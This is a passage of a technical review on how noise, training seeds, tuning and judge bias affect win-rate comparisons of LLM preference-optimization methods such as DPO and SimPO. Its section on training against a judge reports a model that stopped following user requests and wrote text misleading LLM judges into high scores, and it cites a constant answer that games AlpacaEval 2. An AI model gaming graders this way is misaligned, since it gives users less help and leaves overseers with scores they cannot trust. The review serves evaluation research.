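On tests with known answers, a correlation of about one half between two models' scores on the same questions seems realistic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that comparing models question by question reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the difference between two models' scores is usually about as noisy as one model's score. If this also holds for judged win rates, two methods near 50% must be about 3.5 points apart for AlpacaEval 2 to separate them. Scores may be more strongly correlated when the two models are copies of the same model trained with different methods, which would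 make smaller gaps detectable.

Researchers can also have each model answer every prompt several times, because some of the noise comes from the random choice of words. In an example from Miller, two answers per prompt reduce the variance of a score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Wang found that in paired comparisons, this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over several answers can help considerably.

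Neither remedy deals with uncertainty about the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges adds error that more prompts cannot reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for choices such as the judge model and its prompt wording. The margins above are therefore the smallest one should expect.

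### Training the same method twice

A paper that trains each method once cannot show how much its result depends on the random seed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), five DPO runs that differed only in seed had AlpacaEval 2 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found more variation for SimPO, with three runs on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B averaging a raw win rate of 33.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

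The second paper used these runs to test its own method, GAPO, which averaged 38.2%. After length control, the worst GAPO run beat the best SimPO run by 33.9% to 33.0%, so the seed probably doesn't explain GAPO's lead. But every run answered the same 805 prompts, so the spread between runs doesn't measure how the result would change with other prompts.

Scores on some tests without a judge vary more from run to run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to reason in Greek. Three runs of one recipe scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, where the margin of sampling error was ±3.4 points. The differences between recipes that they had spent weeks interpreting were all smaller than this 7.7-point range. They would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and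 about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

Two runs of the same method can differ more on some types of problem than they do overall. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on problems with four events. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall.

The errors from prompts and seeds combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{methods}}^2\approx \text{SE}_{A-B}^2+\frac{2\tau^2}{s}$$

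where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $s$ is the number of runs per method. On 805 prompts, with win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, one run of each method gives a margin of ±3.8 points if $\tau$ is 0.6 and ±5.2 if it is 1.4. Five runs of each reduce these margins to ±3.5 and ±3.9. The figures are slightly too high, because the random choice of words contributes to both terms.

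### Tuning and the best of many attempts

If a researcher tries 20 equally good variants of a method, their measured win rates will still differ by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard error on 805 prompts is 1.76 points. The highest-scoring variant will therefore appear about 3.3 points better than the average variant.

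Using the same prompts for every variant makes part of the error common to all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner's margin from luck alone falls to 2.3 points, but variation between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4, raises it to 3.5.

Researchers can also make a method look better by tuning it more than another. If they try 20 settings for a new method and three for DPO, and all 23 models are equally good, the new method's highest-scoring model will beat DPO's by about 1.8 points on average, assuming independent errors. Choosing the highest-scoring model can also favor models that match the judge's biases, which is a separate problem from luck.

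Settings also affect results, and some methods are harder to tune than others. *ξ-DPO* (2026) examines why SimPO's $\beta$ and its margin, $\gamma$, are difficult to set, and replaces them with a single value calculated from the training data. A researcher who gives SimPO and DPO the same number of attempts may still find a good setting for only one of them.

If researchers tune a method on the same prompts they use for the final comparison, its score may partly reflect luck in which settings they picked. They can avoid this by tuning on different prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose settings for DPO and PPO by their win rates on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores.

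Comparing many methods at once also makes false positives more likely. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would still show a difference in about two of those pairs. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, concludes from a comparison of six models that claims about their order require both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

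### Eight methods with the same training procedure

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) tests how many of the claimed differences between methods remain after careful tuning. It compares DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO with four less widely used methods (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). For each base model, the researchers started every method from the same SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, usually with three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

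ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT and preference optimization in one stage and have no $\beta$. The researchers separated the stages and added a $\beta$ to both methods. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In the main experiment, tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Comparing the original ORPO with DPO would have shown a large difference that came mostly from the training procedure.

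The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column gives the best score from the tuning grid, and the fourth gives the average score of the three best settings.

| Method | Type of loss | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, top three | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
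| DPO | pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |
| SFT only | none | 10.3% | – | 2.6% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

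The four pairwise methods score within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard errors are about 0.8 points. ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest top-three average of the four, so its first place depends on one especially good setting. SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points, whereas Meng and colleagues reported that it led the next-best method by at least 3.6 points with other models. On Arena-Hard, SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but the confidence intervals overlap. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the methods perform about as well as DPO or worse.

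The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is much clearer. Pairwise methods score about five points higher on average on both benchmarks, and the worst of them beats the best pointwise method. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and only one puts the four highest scores in the pairwise group, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiment, each pointwise method was tried with at least 24 combinations of settings, compared with 18 for DPO and seven for SimPO, so more tuning does not explain the pairwise methods' higher scores.

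The researchers suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Raising the scores of both answers by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise loss, so pointwise training can use capacity to fit the general level of scores for a prompt instead of which answer is better. The researchers expect this to matter most on tasks of medium difficulty. A simulation with tiny neural networks supported the idea, and so did two other experiments. In one, with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, all eight methods scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2. In the other, on the easier task of summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight won more than 90% of comparisons with reference summaries.

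The pairwise methods also did better in tests that didn't use the usual judge. When Kimi K2.5 graded the 8B models on MT-Bench, all four pairwise methods again scored higher than the pointwise ones. On mathematics tests with known answers, versions of Qwen2.5-14B trained with these pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8%, compared with 30.8% to 31.0% for the pointwise ones. In a more controlled test, the researchers put AlphaPO's scoring formula into both kinds of loss, and the 14B model averaged 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise one. With the 7B model, the difference was only 0.2 points.

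This study does not prove that the pairwise methods are equally good. With Mistral 7B, SimPO beat IPO on Arena-Hard by 22.3% to 15.9%, well beyond the margins of error, although IPO led on AlpacaEval 2. The paper doesn't report how much the judged scores vary across training seeds, so some of these gaps may be partly due to chance. The study does show that a lead of a few points over DPO is weak evidence for a new method unless DPO was tuned equally carefully.

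### Twenty methods without a judge

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, avoided judges by training and testing models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All models came from the Qwen 2.5 Instruct family. In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 of its variants, five times each.

None of the variants significantly beat DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, and its p-value of 0.013 would pass an ordinary 5% test but not the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026 for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

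Some of the variants could still be better than DPO on this test, and ORPO may well be. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a one-point gain 80% of the time would take about 80 runs per method, even without the Bonferroni correction. Li's paper states that five runs are enough for this, but that is inconsistent with the standard deviation it reports.

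A bug in the training program adds to the uncertainty. The program used the same data order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs. The paper still reports some spread in accuracy for every method and does not explain why. After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT and four preference methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and their ranking stayed the same.

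Li also compared these five methods at several model sizes. Strict scoring requires the answer in the expected format, while flexible scoring accepts other formats.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
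| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO went from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B with strict scoring, but came fourth at 7B with flexible scoring. Its first place therefore depended on formatting, which Li also considers the main reason for the reversal. Its two-point lead over DPO is about the size of the margin of error on 1,319 problems. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed fault, so the 7B ranking probably rests on one distinct run per method.

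Li did not tune the methods either, and the settings may have suited DPO better than SimPO. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the methods for mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, the best $\beta$ was also 0.1 for DPO but 20 for SimPO. Their training data and starting model were different, so the best values for Li's experiment may also differ. Still, SimPO's poor results at 1.5B may be due more to its settings than to the method.

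The study covers one model family and mathematical training data. At 7B, Li used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it probably does not explain the reversal, but Li could not test full training at 7B.

Differences between methods also nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5B parameters, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder mathematics test. A method's advantage may therefore appear only on tasks close to its training data.

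### What a judge could detect

A good judge with 805 prompts should be able to tell whether preference optimization made a large difference to a model's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, every method that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested at least doubled the SFT model's score on AlpacaEval 2. But even a gain that large can disappear under another test procedure, as it did when the SimPO models were re-judged. A judge should also detect a poor setting that lowers the score by eight points, or a five-point gap between two groups of methods.

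A language model judge could not reliably rank DPO, IPO and ORPO from one training run each when their tuned scores are about 1.4 points apart. Even with unlimited prompts, detecting a gap of that size 80% of the time would take about three runs per method if the standard deviation between runs of the same method is 0.6 points, and about 16 if it is 1.4 points.

Testing with more prompts and seeds would settle the ranking only for the base model and dataset used. On AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a different winner for each base model: DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B and IPO on Mistral 7B. To claim that one method is generally better, researchers need to show a consistent lead across several models and datasets. Meng and colleagues came closer to this than most when they found that SimPO led consistently on AlpacaEval 2, but they tuned every method themselves.

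## Can a method win by pleasing the judge?

Repeating an experiment with new prompts and seeds will probably erase a lead that came from luck, but a method that wins because its models write what the judge likes will keep its lead as long as the judge stays the same.

A method can gain this kind of lead in three ways. The judge, or a model that imitates it, may supply the training signal, so that the trained model learns directly what the judge rewards. A researcher may try many versions of a method and keep the one with the highest win rate. Or researchers across a field may publish, copy and build on the methods that score well. The judge takes part in training only in the first case. In the other two it grades finished models, but selecting by win rate still favors any versions or methods that happen to match its preferences, even if nobody intends this.

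### How much of a winner's lead is real?

Suppose each method's score is the sum of two parts:

$$S = Q + J$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the models the method produces, and $J$ is whatever the judge rewards beyond quality, such as a pleasant tone or needless length. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed across the candidate methods, a method that scores $s$ points above the average has an expected advantage in quality of

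$$s\times\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_J^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_J$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give this formula for a simple case in which a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise. The fraction is quality's share of the variance. If the standard deviation is 1 point for quality and 3 points for the judge-pleasing part, the share is 1 / (1 + 9), or one tenth. A method that leads the average by 5 points is then probably better by only half a point.

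Choosing the method with the highest score is still a little better than choosing at random. The highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 5.9 points. The winner's quality is only 0.59 points above average, so nine-tenths of its lead doesn't reflect better quality. Choosing by quality itself would gain 1.87 points on average. Choosing by the judge's scores therefore achieves 32% of the possible improvement, which is also the correlation between score and quality.

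Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the captured share for single answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement was about which prompts had received good answers overall. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement a perfect choice would have brought, not far from the 27% the simple model predicts.

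Much of that loss came from coarse scoring, not from the judge's preferences. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When it compared two answers directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, the captured share rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 of those pairs were deliberately easy.

In comparisons of training methods, random errors mostly average out over the prompts, leaving in $J$ only preferences that consistently affect a method's answers. But differences in quality between methods are small too, so averaging doesn't guarantee a favorable ratio. The values 1 and 3 are only illustrative, and none of the studies in this section measures the two spreads for a set of training methods.

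### What if quality and judge appeal go together?

Independence is a convenient assumption, and probably a wrong one. If the two parts have a correlation $r$, quality's share of the lead becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2+r\,\sigma_Q\sigma_J}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_J^2+2r\,\sigma_Q\sigma_J}$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 3, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 10% to 19%. Such a correlation could arise if methods that produce clearer explanations also produce the longer answers that the judge scores higher. With a perfect correlation, the ranking is entirely correct, but the share is still only 25% because the judge exaggerates every lead fourfold.

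A negative correlation is more dangerous. The share falls to zero at −1/3 and to −7% at −0.5, where the winner is on average worse than a method chosen at random. That could happen if the methods that gain the most approval do so by making models sound more certain than they should.

Even a positive correlation has a drawback, because selecting for quality also spreads whatever traits accompany it. Hahm and colleagues, who had trained a model to mention "AI" in its better answers, repeated the experiment with a much weaker link, so that answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the others. Choosing the best of 16 answers by a reward model's score still raised the share with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

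In their original setup, the keyword also spread when the researchers used four outside reward models to choose answers. All four preferred answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. An unbiased scorer therefore doesn't protect against a trait that happens to come with quality. However, the researchers deliberately built the link between the keyword and quality into the model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

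### Overoptimization

If the parts of a score are independent and normally distributed, quality always accounts for some of the lead. Harder selection would then improve quality by less than it raises the score, but would never reduce quality. Gao and colleagues found that in practice harder selection can reduce it.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people, because measuring overoptimization with people would have taken too many votes. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. A language model was then optimized against one of the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. Both the smaller model's score and the gold score rose at first, but with further optimization the gold score fell while the smaller model's score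 kept rising.

This is overoptimization, and the gold score followed simple curves:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad \text{PPO}:\ d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. $\alpha$ mainly reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

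They think the decline happens mostly because optimization produces answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then make answers longer than is useful. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Penalizing distance from the starting model did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, and worked much like stopping earlier.

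Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model adds nothing. More data raises this ceiling slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gains.

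Methods that learn from the same preference pairs would share a limit on how much those pairs can improve a model. If one method pushes a model past that limit, the judge's score may keep rising after the model's quality has stopped improving.

DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality for DPO and similar methods, and the curve for PPO fitted their results well. Adding a length correction to training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The study measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4, so the decline did show up in the judge's verdicts. A judge can detect the decline only if it does not share the flaws that training exploits. In AlpacaFarm, the decline was no longer visible when one GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the verdicts.

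### Training models against a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted Gao and colleagues' design to language model judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others, which had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, reasoned first.

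Each trained judge then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The models being trained were already post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, during which gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every model trained with a judge that did not reason overoptimized. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then fell sharply. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

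With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising instead. The table shows how well five of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before they were used for training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold scores changed afterward.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
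| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | rose |

Agreement did not predict overoptimization. The judge with the highest agreement led to it, and the one with the lowest did not appear to. A fixed set of answers tests agreement only on the kinds of answer it contains, while training searches for new kinds.

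The rising scores were as bad a sign as the falling ones. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster, so the researchers read the answers. The Llama model had stopped doing what users asked and was instead writing text that misled the judge into giving it high marks. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used the same strategy. The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate the score, because the researchers had seen similar behavior in early tests. Further changes to the instructions did not stop the strategy from misleading gpt-oss-120b.

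The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues entered the Llama model in Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They entered a second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The table shows the results with style control.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
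| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On creative writing, a small model that no longer followed instructions ranked above Gemini 2.5 and the judge itself. The model trained with the pairwise judge also relied on misleading text, and it came within a point of o3 on the hard prompts. Without style control, this model won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, so style control removed some of its advantage but left it near the top of both rankings.

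These results undermine the usual assumption that a rising gold score means success. That was true in Gao and colleagues' setup because the gold model defined the truth. In this experiment, the gold-standard judge could be manipulated in the same way as the judges it had taught, and only reading the answers revealed the failure. Gao and colleagues expected their own models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model, but warned that more capable systems might.

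The effect was not universal. The models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attributed to the different starting models. The Llama model trained with the scoring judge also did much worse on hard prompts, though its 39.1% was still above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27.4%.

A model with no skill can beat strong models if someone designs its output to exploit the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 for a model that gave the same uninformative answer to every prompt.

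### Do ordinary method papers have this problem?

Models in a typical preference optimization paper have much less opportunity to exploit the judge. Liu and colleagues' models received scores for more than a million of their own answers, which gave them many chances to find answers that fooled the judge. DPO and SimPO usually train on a fixed set of pairs, without scoring the model's new answers. If GPT-4 labeled the pairs, the model can still learn some of GPT-4's preferences through preference leakage, but it can't search for the judge's weaknesses.

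A researcher who picks the best of 20 versions applies even less pressure. The choice carries at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3, bits of information about what the judge likes. Selection can favor a version that is slightly more verbose or agreeable than the others, but it cannot produce an elaborate deception that none of the versions already contains. Wholesale manipulation is therefore unlikely to explain a published lead of a few points over DPO. A modest bias towards versions that suit the judge is much more plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

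Liu and colleagues also tried an ordinary Qwen3 4B model as the reasoning judge, without training it to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Its scores for the trained models rose quickly, while those from gpt-oss-120b improved only a little. The trained models did not collapse or become spectacularly deceptive, but most of their apparent progress showed up only in the scores from the judge that supplied the reward. However, reinforcement learning optimizes against a judge more strongly than choosing among finished models does.

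*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary practice. It studies a method called Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger model, the annotator, rates them alongside a reference answer. The model then trains with DPO's loss on pairs whose ratings differ clearly. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated all the answers and judged the final models on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4o was also one of the two baselines in that evaluation.

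This arrangement lets a model learn which responses GPT-4o rates highly. Tsai and colleagues also ran the method with open models as annotators, which shows how much of the gain depended on GPT-4o's ratings. The table gives the rise in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge in every case.

| Starting model | Annotator | Gain against GPT-4o | Gain against GPT-4-0613 |
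|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 2 | 9.5 | 20.3 |

If the method had worked only by teaching models to match GPT-4o's preferences, the gains should have largely disappeared with other annotators. For Mistral, 82% of the gain remained against one baseline and all of it against the other. For Llama, 62% and 45% remained. The lost gains may have come from matching GPT-4o's preferences, or Llama 3.1 70B may have been a less accurate annotator.

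The part that remained may not reflect real quality either. The researchers did not record which model wrote the reference answers in the runs with open annotators, so GPT-4o's writing may still have been in the training data. Open models may also rate responses much as GPT-4o does. Each configuration had only one training run, and Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as suggestive.

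A more suspicious result is that the trained 8B model scored 45.3% against GPT-4o, higher than Llama 3.1 70B's 41.4%. Tsai and colleagues point to a similar result on the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, where a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SimPO scored 44.7% and Llama 3 70B scored 34.4%. They take this as a reason not to treat such a win as proof of a better algorithm.

Few people would expect the small models to be more capable overall than models from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters. The benchmark must be rewarding something that preference optimization can change without adding much general ability. That could be a style that people like or one that only the judge likes, and the win rates aren't enough to tell which.

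### Tuning by win rate

Tuning is the most direct way for a researcher to select for the judge's preferences without noticing. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates at the start of each experiment and kept the better one. The two differed by 5 to 10 points in win rate against GPT-4-0613, which is larger than the gains over DPO reported for most new methods. A better learning rate usually produces a better model, so judge appeal probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But if a single setting can change the score this much, a researcher who tries many settings has a lot of variation to select from.

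Some researchers don't use win rate to choose training settings. Najafi and Fyshe chose theirs by how often the training objective's internal score ranked the preferred answer in a held-out pair above the rejected one. This keeps the benchmark's judge out of the tuning. But most of the pairs had UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so a setting could still do well by matching GPT-4's preferences, which the judge may share.

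The clearest evidence that developers choose among versions by their scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies privately tested several variants of a model there and published only the one that did best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points. On the usual Arena scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of their comparisons.

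That lead can come from a mix of luck, real quality and appeal to the voters, and the simulation does not show how much each contributes for real models. It does show that choosing among 20 variants can matter even if none of them was trained on the votes. The same strategy is easier on a benchmark with a language model judge, because anyone can run AlpacaEval 2 as often as they like without others seeing the failed attempts.

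### Selection by a whole field

Selection can also happen after publication. Methods that beat DPO on the usual benchmarks attract attention, so later researchers borrow their ideas and compare new methods with them. Suppose each new generation of methods scores 3 points higher than the last, but only a tenth of each gain comes from better quality. After five generations, win rates would have risen by 15 points, with only 1.5 of those points due to better quality. This could happen even if every paper reported its results honestly and every comparison was repeatable.

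The early history of AlpacaEval is the best example of a field moving towards a judge's preferences. Answers grew longer, and the benchmark added a length correction in response, but the field still selects for the judge's other preferences. Feuer and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they compared five methods, whose ranking by win rate was almost the reverse of their ranking on knowledge tests. But they compared only those five, all trained from one model, and preference optimization could have lowered the test scores for other reasons.

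The Chatbot Arena votes for the Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO suggest that people like its answers too, but they don't show whether SimPO's lead over DPO reflects better answers. To find out how strongly the field favors methods that appeal to model judges, researchers would have to train models on the same data using methods from several years, then check whether the newer methods raise scores from the usual judges more than ratings from people.

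## How can a judge's verdict be checked and corrected?

Researchers can check a judge by having people compare some of the same answers. The human verdicts show how often the judge is wrong and which side its errors favor, and a formula can then correct the win rates it produces. These formulas treat human verdicts as the truth, so a corrected win rate estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers, which may differ from how accurate or safe those answers are.

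### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Let $p$ be a model's true win rate and $q$ the win rate the judge reports. The judge reports a true win as a win with probability $s$ and a true loss as a loss with probability $t$. The reported wins are the true wins it recognizes plus the true losses it gets wrong:

$$q = sp+(1-t)(1-p) = (s+t-1)\,p+(1-t)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected win rate:

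$$p=\frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a judge with $s=0.9$ and $t=0.7$, giving it 1,000 answers to judge and another 200 with human labels. The usual 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

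The formula works only with the right error rates, which can differ between training methods. In the example below, the judge misses many of method A's losses, perhaps because it is biased toward the writing style of A's models.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate, $p$ | 50% | 55% |
| Chance that the judge reports a true win, $s$ | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the judge reports a true loss, $t$ | 0.60 | 0.75 |
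| Win rate the judge reports, $q$ | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Corrected with each method's own error rates | 50% | 55% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 63.2% | 42.1% |

Method B is better, but the judge scores A 10 points higher. Correcting each score with that method's own error rates restores the true order, but correcting both with the average rates, $s=0.80$ and $t=0.675$, widens A's false lead to 21 points.

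Using the same error rates to correct both methods' scores cannot fix a wrong ranking. The formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, here 0.475, so the gap roughly doubles but the order stays the same. Researchers therefore need human labels for each method's answers, and cannot measure a judge's error rates once on a public dataset and apply them to every method.

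*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this problem. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, and Mistral Large marked them right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. Using separate error rates for each model reduced the estimated deficit to 0.2 points, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

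The interval was so wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator $s+t-1$, called Youden's J, measures this ability. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a number near zero magnifies errors in the estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treating a large difference as a warning against using the same error rates for both models.

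A small difference in J does not guarantee that two methods can safely share a correction. In the example with methods A and B, J is 0.45 for A and 0.50 for B, yet the shared correction fails badly because the judge is more generous to A than to B, both when the method wins and when it loses. Fiedler also found a false lead in mathematics, where the difference in J could have been zero, and does not treat passing this check as proof that sharing is safe. Comparing $s$ and $t$ separately would reveal more than comparing J alone.

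### Prediction-powered inference

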